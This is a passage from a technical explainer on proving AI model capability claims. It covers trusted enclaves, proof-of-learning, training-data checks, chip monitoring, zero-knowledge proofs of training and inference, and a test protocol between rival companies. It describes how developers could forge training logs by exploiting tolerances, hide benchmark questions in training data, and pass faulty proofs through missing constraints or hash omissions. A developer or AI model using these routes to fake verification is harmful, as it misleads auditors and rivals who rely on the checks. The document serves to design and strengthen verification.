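Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could break an enclave only by colluding with the chip maker. TEE.fail weakens this argument, because a provider that can extract the keys doesn't need the maker's help. The risk may still be small for an ordinary cloud customer, since the provider would risk its business and has little interest in one customer's data. But a developer that tests its own model on its own servers has unlimited access to them and a direct interest in the score. The Gemini pilot had this arrangement, on a machine with one of the affected Intel technologies. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the machine, but the attestation alone could not rule out tampering.

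Moving the machine to the evaluator's building would protect the test but expose the weights. Some developers already accept a version of this risk. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google offers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on a platform customers can run on their own premises, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. For a dispute between rivals, a third party's data centre would be safer, with the machine sealed and observers from both sides present. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes purpose-built devices for evaluations that keep both sides' information private, but these are not yet available for tests.

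A developer could also combine the two methods. It would run the integer version in the enclave, and the evaluator would then reveal a random sample of the questions. The developer would make a zero-knowledge proof for each one against the same weight commitment. A forged attestation would not help the developer pass this check, but each sampled question and answer would have to fit within the prover's length limit.

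The evaluator has to trust the chip maker wherever the machine is. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If a Chinese evaluator tests an American model on their chips, it has to trust that no maker has certified a false key or hidden a backdoor in its secret firmware, even under pressure from the US government. That government might want the evaluator to believe the developer's claim, so the evaluator can't assume that the maker and the developer have separate interests. An American evaluator would have the same problem with a Chinese chip.

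Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. With an integer version of the model, the evaluator could require an American and a Chinese machine to give identical answers. But both machines would then hold the weights and the questions, so an attacker could steal them by breaking into either one.

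## Proving facts about training

A test score measures what a finished model can do. A developer may also want to support its claim with facts about training, such as how much computing power it used, what procedure it followed, or that the test questions were not in the training data. These facts are less direct evidence than a score, and to prove them, the developer must account for weeks or months of computation instead of a few hundred answers.

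### Compute, procedure and absent test questions

Models trained with more computing power, or compute, tend to be more capable. But Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that scaling laws, which relate a model's quality to its training compute, do not reliably predict what it can do on particular tasks. A developer could prove that it spent $100 million on a training run even if the run went badly. It could even waste the compute on purpose, since a run that barely changes the weights performs as many operations as a useful one.

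A proof of the training procedure would show that the weights came from the stated mix of data, number of steps and share of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This could make surprising claims more credible, such as a claim that a cheap new method produced a strong model. But nobody can calculate a model's score from its training procedure, so someone still has to test the model.

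A proof that the test questions were absent from the training data makes a benchmark score more credible, but does not itself measure performance. It adds little if the evaluator wrote the questions after the developer committed to the weights, because the developer could not have trained on them. It matters for public benchmarks that are older than the model, but even a perfect proof that the exact questions were missing would not rule out reworded copies. Checking a sample of the training data also cannot prove absence, because the claim covers every item.

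### What proof-of-learning records

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and works out the gradient, which says how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x. Suppose w is 2, and a training example says that x = 3 should give 9. The prediction is 6. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. If η is 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, and the prediction improves to 6.54.

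Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a log of these steps as evidence that a developer really trained a model. They had in mind disputes over stolen models, and companies that hire other people's computers for training. The developer's log contains:

- the weights, saved at regular intervals
- a list of the examples used at each step
- a hash of those examples
- the learning rate and other settings.

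The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then repeats part of the run.

1. It applies a statistical test to the first set of weights to see whether they look random. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.
2. For each pass through the training data, it ranks the intervals by how far the weights moved.
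3. It takes the intervals with the largest movements, loads the weights saved at the start of each, and repeats the training steps.
4. It compares the result with the weights saved at the end of the interval and accepts a difference below a set tolerance.

The verifier focuses on large weight changes because honest training usually moves the weights gradually, while a forger who takes a shortcut to the final weights will probably make a large jump somewhere. The statistical test in the first step is sensitive enough that, on two image classifiers, it detected that the weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other.

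The verifier needs a tolerance because repeating a step on a graphics processor gives slightly different weights, due to the same rounding differences that make a model's replies vary. The next step starts from those different weights, so the error grows. Jia and colleagues measured this on an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, using the distance between two independently trained models as the unit. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and order of examples, it was about 0.97, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Settings that make the arithmetic more repeatable reduced the error to 0.58, but they slowed the training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not help on a second, larger model. The verifier therefore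 has to check short intervals and accept a small error in each.

### Why a forged log can pass

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed that forging can take less.

The underlying weakness is the tolerance. The verifier confirms only that each checked interval ends near the next set of saved weights, not that training leads all the way from the first weights to the last. If the tolerance is 1% of the distance between two unrelated models and the log has 200 intervals, permitted errors that all point in the same direction can add up to twice that distance. A forger can use these errors to make a log end at weights that the recorded training did not produce. A stricter tolerance permits less error, but if it is smaller than the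 normal variation between processors, honest developers fail too.

Checking the log also exposes the model, because the verifier needs the saved weights and the training examples to repeat an interval, and the last saved weights are the finished model. A closed developer might share these with a court or a trusted auditor, but not with a competitor. The two sides could run the check inside trusted hardware, as they would a private benchmark, but that hardware would have to be powerful enough to train the model.

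### Checking the data through the model's memory

Unlike somebody who stole a model, a developer that wants to hide some of its training data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend even more on a convincing forgery. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore look for evidence that would hold up against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. They add two checks to the training log.

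The first takes the starting weights and the order of the data out of the developer's hands. With d₁ to dₙ for the training examples and r for a 32-bit number that the developer picks, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r).

The number r lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later alters one example in its log, the seed changes, and the completely different order it produces will not match the saved weights. The developer also cannot easily design examples that push the weights towards a chosen target, because it must fix all the examples before it knows when the model will train on each.

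The second check uses the fact that a model predicts text better just after training on it. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. In an honest log, M rises sharply at the first weights saved after the model trained on d, then gradually falls. The verifier can look for this pattern by running the saved models on 1% of the data from each interval, without repeating any training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their two checks together take 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

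They trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and simulated several kinds of forgery. When they joined the logs of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later models showed no memorization of the data before it. When they smoothed over the jump by averaging the weights on either side, the averaged weights did not show the expected memorization of their own data. They also tested logs that listed more data than the model had trained on, as a developer would to exaggerate its training. The check could distinguish an interval from an honest one when 5%, 50% or 95% of its data had been left out of training. It gives only an upper limit on the missing share, so the verifier has to retrain a suspicious interval to confirm the forgery.

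Extra data the developer leaves out of the log are harder to detect, since the verifier cannot test whether the model has memorized text that the verifier does not have. Retraining an interval did reveal when 50% more web text or 5% computer code had been added, and large additions also changed the weights in unusual ways. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few intervals would escape detection.

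The method therefore cannot show that a benchmark is absent from the training data. Each step of the GPT-2 run used 491,520 tokens, so 500 test questions of 1,000 tokens each would fill about one of the 18,000 steps. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists subjects for future research, including how to prove that a particular sample was not used in training.

The method also does not work for reinforcement learning. The model generates training examples during the run, so the developer cannot hash them beforehand. If new data arrive in large batches, the developer can compute a fresh seed for each batch, as long as the batch is complete before training on it starts.

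It is unknown how well the memory check works on a frontier model. In Pythia, a family of open models, the pattern became clearer as the models got larger, but the largest Pythia model tested had one billion weights, and Llama 4 Maverick has 400 times as many. The pattern was also weaker near the end of training. As with the original proof-of-learning, the verifier has to see the data, the code and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated set of machines that both sides trust.

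### Monitoring the chips

A training log describes only the run the developer chooses to disclose. It does not show whether the developer also used the same chips for something else or had the number of chips it claims. Shavit designed a monitoring scheme for this problem, modelled on the inspections that verify nuclear agreements.

The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a log of every training run, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a log. The two sides would then confirm, without revealing the data or the weights, that repeating the logged training would produce the snapshot.

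Shavit mainly aims to detect large training runs that break a law or a treaty. For a capability claim, the same records could show that a run used as many chips as the developer says, and that the weights the developer later tested came from that run. But matching the weights to the run depends on a version of proof-of-learning that resists forgery, which Shavit treats as an unsolved problem. The paper proposes the scheme but does not test it. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips suitable for large training runs, many without the security features the scheme requires.

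### What a zero-knowledge proof of training must cover

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep the weights and data secret, and the verifier would not need a tolerance. For the single-weight model, a proof of inference would cover only the prediction of 6 from the committed weight and example. To prove training, the developer would also have to prove that the gradient is −18, that the new weight is 2.18, and that the next step starts from 2.18.

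In a language model, the program computes the gradients by working backwards through the layers, which is called backpropagation. For each matrix product C = AB in the original computation, it computes two more. If G is the gradient for C, the gradients for A and B are

G × Bᵀ and Aᵀ × G,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The developer therefore has to prove about three times as many matrix products as for inference, though it can use the same techniques. It also has to prove the update of every weight. Adam, a common update rule, adjusts each weight using running averages of its past gradients, and this takes a square root and a division.

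Finally, the developer has to link the steps by proving that each one starts with the weights the previous one produced, all the way back to the starting weights, and uses the right examples from the committed data. One commitment to the weights is enough for testing, because they stay the same, but training changes them at every step. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, so making a million such commitments on the same machine would take about 74 years.

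Researchers have so far proved training only for small models, or for small changes to larger ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes zkDL, a 2023 system that covers the full training of image networks with tens of millions of weights. According to Liang and colleagues, a later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Their own system, zkLLMPoT, avoids having to prove training by proving a result of the finished model instead. They also report that proofs for a privacy-preserving kind of training can take around 100 hours even on a small set of images.

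VeriLoRA handles language models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. It proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving a single step for a 13-billion-weight model takes about 250 seconds on an A100 graphics processor.

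### From one step to a whole run

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million steps one after another would take 250 million seconds, or about eight years. A developer that had saved the weights at every step could prove many steps at the same time, and a thousand processors would finish in about three days. But these estimates are for fine-tuning. In pre-training, the main phase of training, the program has to update every weight, and each step usually covers far more text.

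Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, gives an idea of the difference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put its training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, that is about 15.6 trillion tokens. FlashProve needs about 0.56 picoseconds for each weight and token, so

0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹² seconds,

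or about 112,000 years on a single processor. Backpropagation would roughly triple this. Using all 16,384 processors, the developer would need about 20 years, and that leaves out the updates and the new weight commitments. The paper gives the training of a model of this class as roughly ten million GPU-hours, so the proof would take about 300 times as long as the training.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a 2025 report by Baker and others on verifying international AI agreements put the overhead much higher, at about 500,000 times the cost of training, and added that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture. On a training budget of $100 million, that overhead would come to $50 trillion. Even the figure of 300 times, which is based on the speed of a much newer prover and ignores several parts of the work, would mean spending about $30 billion.

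Another obstacle is that the computation has to be proved in whole numbers. The developer can make an integer version of a finished model and test that on a benchmark, but the same approach doesn't work for a finished training run. Rounding would change the weights slightly at the first step, and Jia and colleagues found that small differences grow until the two runs have little in common. The proof would be about a different model from the one the developer trained. The developer could use integer arithmetic for the whole run from the start, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose pre-training used only 8-bit integers.

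### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proofs of frontier training are possible if the developer prepares for them before the run and proves only a random sample of it. Their protocol combines several methods from earlier sections.

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its training data, its starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure. The description itself stays private.
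2. The auditor picks some of the committed data at random. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the processors hash six arrays of numbers for each layer at every step. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain, so that it cannot change an earlier one later.
4. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash the data that pass between the machines. The auditor owns the taps, so the developer cannot invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place.
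5. When the record is final, the auditor opens a secret random number that it committed to before training. This number decides which steps, layers and array entries the developer has to prove.
6. The developer repeats the chosen computations from saved weights and makes zero-knowledge proofs that they agree with the published hashes.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the processors perform, including the rounding after every addition. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. The rounding also rules out checking a matrix product with a random vector, because that check adds the numbers in a different order and so rounds them differently, which would make an honest result fail. The auditor instead picks 4,605 entries of the product at random, and the developer proves each one separately. By the spot-check formula, if 1% of the entries are wrong,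 the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

Because the auditor expects an exact match, a forger can no longer exploit the tolerance. But the developer has to make its training exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the estimated cost. The figures below are for a model like Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and a $100 million training budget.

| Part of the protocol | Share of the training budget | Basis |
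|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6 to 8.2% | measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 0.5 to 1.5% | estimate |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Proofs of the random sample | about 0.33% | estimate |
| Total | about 2 to 10% | estimate |

The only measurement in the table comes from eight H100s in one machine. The slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so longer texts would probably raise it further. The measurement does not cover a common way of training very large models, in which several processors in a machine share each matrix product. The available methods for making that repeatable reduce the communication speed between the processors by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose writing new software for it.

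The developer could also need much more storage than the table suggests, because the estimate covers only the last 100 steps. One copy of the weights is about 810 gigabytes. To let the auditor pick any step of a 100,000-step run after it ends, the developer would have to keep about 81,000 terabytes, or save fewer copies and be able to recreate the steps between them exactly.

### Comparing 500,000 times with 10 percent

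The two estimates are so far apart largely because they cover different amounts of work. Baker and others considered a proof of the training computation, while the 2026 proposal relies on small samples at two levels. Checking a few thousand entries of each matrix product, instead of all of them, reduces the work for one step by a factor of roughly 100,000. Even then, proving a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost around $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. The estimate of 0.33% therefore includes only ten full steps and 10,600 smaller checks.

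Checking a random sample of training steps detects extensive cheating but will probably miss one well-chosen deviation. If 1% of the steps are wrong, an auditor who checks 1,000 of them has about a 0.004% chance of missing every bad one. If one step in 100,000 is wrong, the same auditor has a 99% chance of missing it. The data for that one step can include an entire benchmark, as the GPT-2 example showed.

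A developer could also put the test questions into its training data before committing to the data. Every proof would still be valid, because the run would follow the declared procedure exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove what its committed data contain by running a public classifier on a random sample, but a sample would probably miss 500 questions among trillions of tokens.

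The protocol is best suited to proving how much compute a run used. The researchers designed it first for a developer that understates its compute to stay below a legal limit, such as the threshold of about 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. A developer that wants to exaggerate its model's ability would instead overstate its compute. The taps would help there too, because training steps that never ran would have produced no network traffic. But the developer could run real steps that don't improve the model, so the auditor would learn how much computation took place, not how capable the model is.

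The protocol would be more useful for a capability claim if the developer also proved the finished model's score on a public test. The paper allows for this, using the same chain of commitments. A reader could then see both how well the model did and which training run it came from.

### What the proposal does not yet cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, until around the middle of 2029. They estimate that the alternative, designing special verification chips, would take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress on thirteen open problems they list in the paper.

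The researchers consider backpropagation the riskiest of these. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that processors use. The first target is a model with only one million weights, and if that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The network taps also need work. They have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and the auditor needs a reliable way to tell which numbers in the model each piece of traffic contains. The taps still can't capture traffic between processors in the same machine.

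Hardware errors are another problem for a protocol that expects exact matches. Processors occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. The researchers estimate that this would happen about 100 to 1,000 times in a run of ten million GPU-hours. A single such error looks the same as tampering, so the auditor needs a way to allow for accidents without letting a dishonest developer pass off tampering as one.

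The current design covers only the pre-training of models that use all their weights for every token, in a single data centre. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer would also have to commit to and prove the choice of experts for each token. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to prove that the committed model wrote the training examples and that the declared rule produced the rewards. If another model gives the rewards, that model needs a training record too. The researchers recommend starting with tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and code.

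A developer that might later want to prove facts about its training has to start keeping records before the run, because it can't create timestamped records of the run after training has finished. It can publish hashes of its data and of the weights at regular intervals without revealing either, and disclose the underlying data or weights only if a dispute arises. Jia and colleagues allowed for this kind of delayed check in 2021.

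## Checking a proof and finding what it gives away

A proof of a benchmark score comes as a folder containing the claim, the weight commitment, a proof file for each answer and usually a program that accepts or rejects each proof file. Whether the recipient can trust the result depends on where the claim, the commitment and the program came from, so most of the recipient's work is checking this before running the program.

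### The recipient's checks

1. Does the claim inside the proof match the announcement?
2. Did the developer publish the weight commitment before anyone drew the questions?
3. Is the checking program the recipient's own?
4. What does the security rest on, and how likely is a false proof to pass?
5. Has anyone independent reviewed the system?

An announcement gives a model's name and a percentage, while the proof contains hashes and token numbers. The recipient has to check that the proof matches the announcement, starting with the questions. Solberg has the verifier convert the text of the questions into tokens, because a developer that did the conversion could substitute a different question. The recipient should also count the proof files, since a missing proof counts as a wrong answer.

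A proof also covers only the tokens it checks, as Ticong points out. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then the letter C. Under FlashProve's default setting, one proof shows that C was the most likely next token after the question and the reasoning. The reasoning counts as input, so an employee could have written it, including the solution. The recipient would also need proofs of the 300 reasoning tokens.

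The recipient has to get the commitment from somewhere other than the folder, such as a public log entry dated before the draw. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, the recipient also needs evidence that the commitment contains a valid set of weights. Sable's security analysis assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, and Solberg suggests a one-time proof of this for each closed model. Song includes a more extensive setup proof in FlashProve-Next. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, that proof took an hour to make on a desktop graphics card and a minute to check.

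A checking program from the developer could accept every proof, valid or not. The recipient should compile one from public source code, or better, use one that someone else wrote from the specification. The program's inputs matter just as much. In the 2024 design by South and colleagues, for example, the checker uses a verification key that is specific to one circuit. If the developer made the key from a different circuit, a correct checker would accept proofs of a different claim. The recipient should therefore generate the key from the published circuit.

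### Reading the security parameters

Developers usually state the chance that a false proof passes as a power of two, but they don't all count the same thing. Solberg gives 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, while Song gives 2⁻⁴⁰ for FlashProve-Next. Solberg's figure is for a single attempt, and Song's covers up to 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. With the same number of attempts, Sable's error would be at most

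2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰³ = 2⁻³⁹,

so the two are almost equal. They also cover different kinds of cheating. Sable's figure applies to a single wrong token, and Song's only to a response in which about half the work or more is wrong.

About 30 of Sable's 103 bits come from a puzzle that takes the prover about a billion hashes to solve on each attempt. The puzzle adds computation to an attempt without making it more likely to fail. The total also depends on small design choices, such as how Sable's lookup argument combines several numbers into one. It uses a separate random factor for each number. A common shortcut uses powers of a single random number instead, which would have made that part of the proof about six times easier to cheat.

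The recipient also needs to know which assumptions the figure depends on. Some zkSNARKs start from a secret random number that somebody has to destroy, because anyone with a copy could forge proofs. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions and don't need a secret. Song makes an extra assumption about a hash function that runs inside the proof, and does not claim security against attackers who can evaluate the hash functions on a quantum computer.

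### How a sound protocol can accept a false claim

A security proof covers a protocol on paper, but the recipient runs code, which checks a circuit that a programmer wrote. If the circuit lacks a constraint, a false computation can satisfy all the remaining constraints, as in the division example where 133,169,215 passed as the result of 1,000 divided by 16.

One forgery in Solberg's tests uses a wrong scale in a step that normalizes the numbers for attention, which changes every token that a small test model generates. Sable rejects it, but would have accepted it if one inequality had been slightly weaker. The tests also corrupt each message of a proof in turn and check that Sable rejects the result. They show that Sable, on a two-layer model, withstands the forgeries its developer thought of.

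Users are unlikely to notice a fault of this kind, because honest proofs still pass. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* gives the example of a bug in one round of a routine that many proof systems use to test commitments. The bug would silently undermine every proof the system produced.

Another common fault is a hash that leaves something out. In the sumcheck example, a prover with a false matrix needed a polynomial g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, and failed because it had to choose g before learning that k = 4. If the programmer left g out of the hash, the prover would know k in advance and could send

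g(k) = 40 + 26k.

The values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 66, which add up to 106. At k = 4 the value is 144, the same as for the true matrices, so the verifier accepts the false product.

In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed faults of this type in several proof systems and named them Frozen Heart. The faults allowed a malicious user to forge proofs of random false statements. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of open-source code that found 36 faulty implementations, affecting 12 proof systems. *What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analyses 141 vulnerabilities in zkSNARK software. Most were in the circuits, usually because a constraint was missing.

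These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered and auditors found many of the known ones before anyone exploited them. Much of the software belonged to blockchain projects, where a forged proof can be worth money and companies pay for audits. FlashProve and Sable both appeared in November 2026, so outsiders have had little time to look for faults in either. Anthropic doesn't maintain FlashProve, so a recipient should also look for faults that others have reported since its release.

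### The 2025 result on Fiat–Shamir

Even a program without bugs relies on an idealised assumption about its hash function. Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method treat the hash function as if it drew a fresh random number for every new input, but a real hash function is a short public program. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that are secure with the ideal function and insecure with a real one, though they had designed those protocols to fail.

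In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found the same failure in GKR, a standard protocol that proves a computation layer by layer with sumchecks. For any real hash function, they can construct a circuit that lets a prover make an accepted proof of a false output. They can also rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but allows a false proof. The security of a proof can therefore depend on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

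In Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green takes the result as a warning that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. The result does rule out a general proof that the method is secure.

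For a proof about a model, the result is mainly a reason to check where the circuit came from. The attack requires a circuit that computes the hash function, which a language model's circuit doesn't need to do. If the circuit is public and follows the model's published architecture, a reviewer can look for anything that doesn't belong. The reviewer can't do this if the developer wrote the circuit and kept it secret.

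Sable uses GKR for its lookups, and its planned compression layer deserves particular attention. That layer will prove that a checker accepted the long proof, so its circuit has to compute the checker's hash function. Solberg uses the same hash function throughout, while Song uses one for the verifier's random numbers and another inside the circuit. An evaluator who takes part in the protocol live can supply the random numbers directly and doesn't have to rely on Fiat–Shamir. But the record would convince only that evaluator, since an outsider couldn't tell whether the two sides had agreed on the numbers beforehand.

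### FlashProve's second checker

Formal verification can remove some of these doubts. FlashProve comes with a prover and two checkers, according to Help Net Security. One checker is a fast C++ program for everyday use, and the other is a slow one written in the proof language Lean.

The researchers used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol: an honest proof passes, a proof of a false statement passes only with negligible probability, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the statement. They also proved that the Lean checker accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, so for that one program the theorem applies to the code as well as the protocol.

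The C++ checker has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof, but a forger would look for a case that the tests missed. A recipient can run the C++ checker first and then run the Lean checker on every proof that matters, or on a random sample of them if checking them all takes too long.

The prover is also unverified. A fault in it cannot make the Lean checker accept a false claim, but it could expose the weights, for example if the random numbers that mask them were predictable. The developer bears that risk, so it has the most reason to audit the prover.

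People still have to read the theorems. Roughly, FlashProve's soundness theorem should establish that if the checker accepts, the prover almost certainly knows weights that match the commitment and produce the answer. If the formal version left out "match the commitment", the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept its proof, but it would be nearly worthless because for almost any answer, there are some weights that produce it. People also have to check the definitions, since the function defined as the model in Lean has to be the one the developer describes. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree, but it supplies a visual tool to help people compare them.

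Lean checks the proofs, so a reviewer doesn't have to read them, which is useful when an AI model writes much of the work. Because Claude had helped to optimise the system, Anthropic included statements that people can audit, according to Infobae. The proof company Succinct took a similar approach with VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems and relies on thirty pages of new arguments that have not been peer reviewed. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that formalizing the main theorems exposed a mistaken claim about zero knowledge. Succinct published the English and Lean statements side by side for reviewers, and does not consider the exercise a substitute for peer review.

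Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, could also have a bug. Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, recommends comparing the results of independent kernels, because a disagreement exposes bugs that using only one would miss.

Other projects are verifying the parts that FlashProve's theorems leave out. A package on Reservoir, Lean's package index, contains proofs about the circuit of SP1, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. These proofs show that any output satisfying SP1's constraints is the correct result of the instruction. The Rust-to-Lean project translated pieces of production code from two proof systems into Lean. AI provers completed some of the proofs, but others required manual work. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a shared library for verifying such protocols, which could save developers from starting over with each new system.

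The number of formal proofs in a paper doesn't show which of its claims are proved. FlashProve-Next has 28 Lean files with 696 definitions and theorems and no gaps in the proofs, but Song labels each claim in the paper as proved in Lean, proved on paper, measured, assumed or still open. One open item is the proof of zero knowledge for the faster version of the prover, which made the 8.4 MB proof of a complete reply.

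### What a proof reveals about the model

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but the recipient can still learn other things from the statement and from how the developer produces the proofs.

- The questions and answers are usually part of the statement, unless the developer proves only the total score.
- FlashProve does not hide the architecture, so a recipient learns such things as the number of layers and experts. Most other systems also treat the architecture as public.
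- The time it takes to make a proof may depend on the weights. Anthropic warns that someone who measured it could learn something about them, and left this problem out of the current version.
- A failure to produce a proof can also be informative. If the prover aborts when a hidden number exceeds a limit, a customer could send many chosen prompts and learn from which ones fail.

Failures of this kind seem to be rare. Solberg ran the integer versions of three models on about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and on 160 sequences designed to cause such failures, and found no case where the prover would have aborted. Someone who knew the weights could still search for an input that would make the prover abort.

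A commitment can also wear out. In the double-length lists that Sable makes from the weights, any half of the entries is enough to calculate the rest. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of four entries. A block of 8.4 million weights has about 4.2 million such groups, so after T proofs a recipient has, on average, a share of

1 − e^(−153T/4,194,304)

of the list. The share reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, and the recipient can then calculate every weight by solving linear equations.

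FlashProve adds random numbers to hide the weights, but they protect only a limited number of openings, so each commitment expires after about 16 million requests. At FlashProve's speed, one graphics processor would take almost five years to reach that limit, and a thousand would take less than two days. A test of 500 questions uses 21 of the 688,127 permitted batches.

Making a new commitment takes 39 minutes, a minor inconvenience for a company that generates proofs for its everyday traffic. Renewal is a bigger problem for the recipient, who can't tell from the commitments whether the developer has switched models. Each hiding commitment contains fresh random numbers, so even two commitments to the same weights look unrelated. The recipient should ask for a proof that the old and new commitments contain the same weights.

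### What it takes to reveal less

FlashProve-Next removes the limit on the number of proofs. The prover still opens random parts of the encoded weights, but inside the zero-knowledge proof. The recipient learns that the opened parts match the commitment without seeing them, so the recipient can't collect them over many proofs.

This requires computing a hash function inside the circuit. Song uses Poseidon2, which is designed for field arithmetic and is the source of the extra assumption. The encoded weights also take up 32 to 64 bytes per weight. For a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, that would be 13 to 26 terabytes, compared with about 200 gigabytes for the four-bit weights themselves. If the time for the setup proof grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same desktop card would need about four weeks.

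Song's tolerance for rounding errors also prevents the leak through failed proofs. An honest provider's software stays within that tolerance, so whether a proof succeeds no longer depends on hidden numbers. But the tolerance also means the recipient has to accept FlashProve-Next's weaker guarantee.

Hiding the architecture is harder. FlashProve-Next keeps the exact configuration inside the proof and publishes only upper limits on the model's size. The prover pads each model to those limits so that proofs from different models look alike. But for models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, the current version still reveals the rough dimensions. Song has left hiding the type of architecture for later.

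A developer that proves a single benchmark can avoid the timing leak without new cryptography by making all the proofs in private and releasing them together at a time agreed in advance, so that nobody learns how long any one of them took. With FlashProve, competitors will still see the architecture.

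## Whether a rival would believe the result

A proof matters most when the recipient would like the claim to be false. Suppose company A won't show its weights to a competitor, B, and B won't trust a result from A, from an auditor that A pays, or from a machine in A's building.

### One test between two companies

A claims that its unreleased mixture-of-experts model answers at least 85% of hard multiple-choice science questions correctly. B's best model gets about 80% right, and B wants to know whether it is really behind before spending money to catch up.

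1. A publishes its weight commitment, architecture and harness in a public log.
2. B writes 1,000 new questions, publishes a salted hash of the answer key and sends A the questions. If A fears a biased selection, the two can draw them jointly from a larger pool.
3. A runs the committed model and returns 1,000 answers, each with a zero-knowledge proof. A missing proof counts as a wrong answer.
4. B checks the proofs with a program that it compiled itself, grades the answers and reveals the key, so that A can dispute the marking.

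With FlashProve and full-length questions, A would need about 2.6 GPU-hours for the proofs, and B could check them one after another in under five hours. Suppose 870 answers are right. The standard error is 1.06 points, so B can be 95% confident that the model would score at least

87 − 1.645 × 1.06 ≈ 85.3%

on an unlimited supply of such questions. A's claim holds, though only just.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists, among the main uses of zero-knowledge proofs, showing that a committed model reaches a claimed value on inputs that an auditor chose. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps, so the test takes no longer for a model that A trained for a year than for one it trained for a week.

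### What B knows and what it takes on trust

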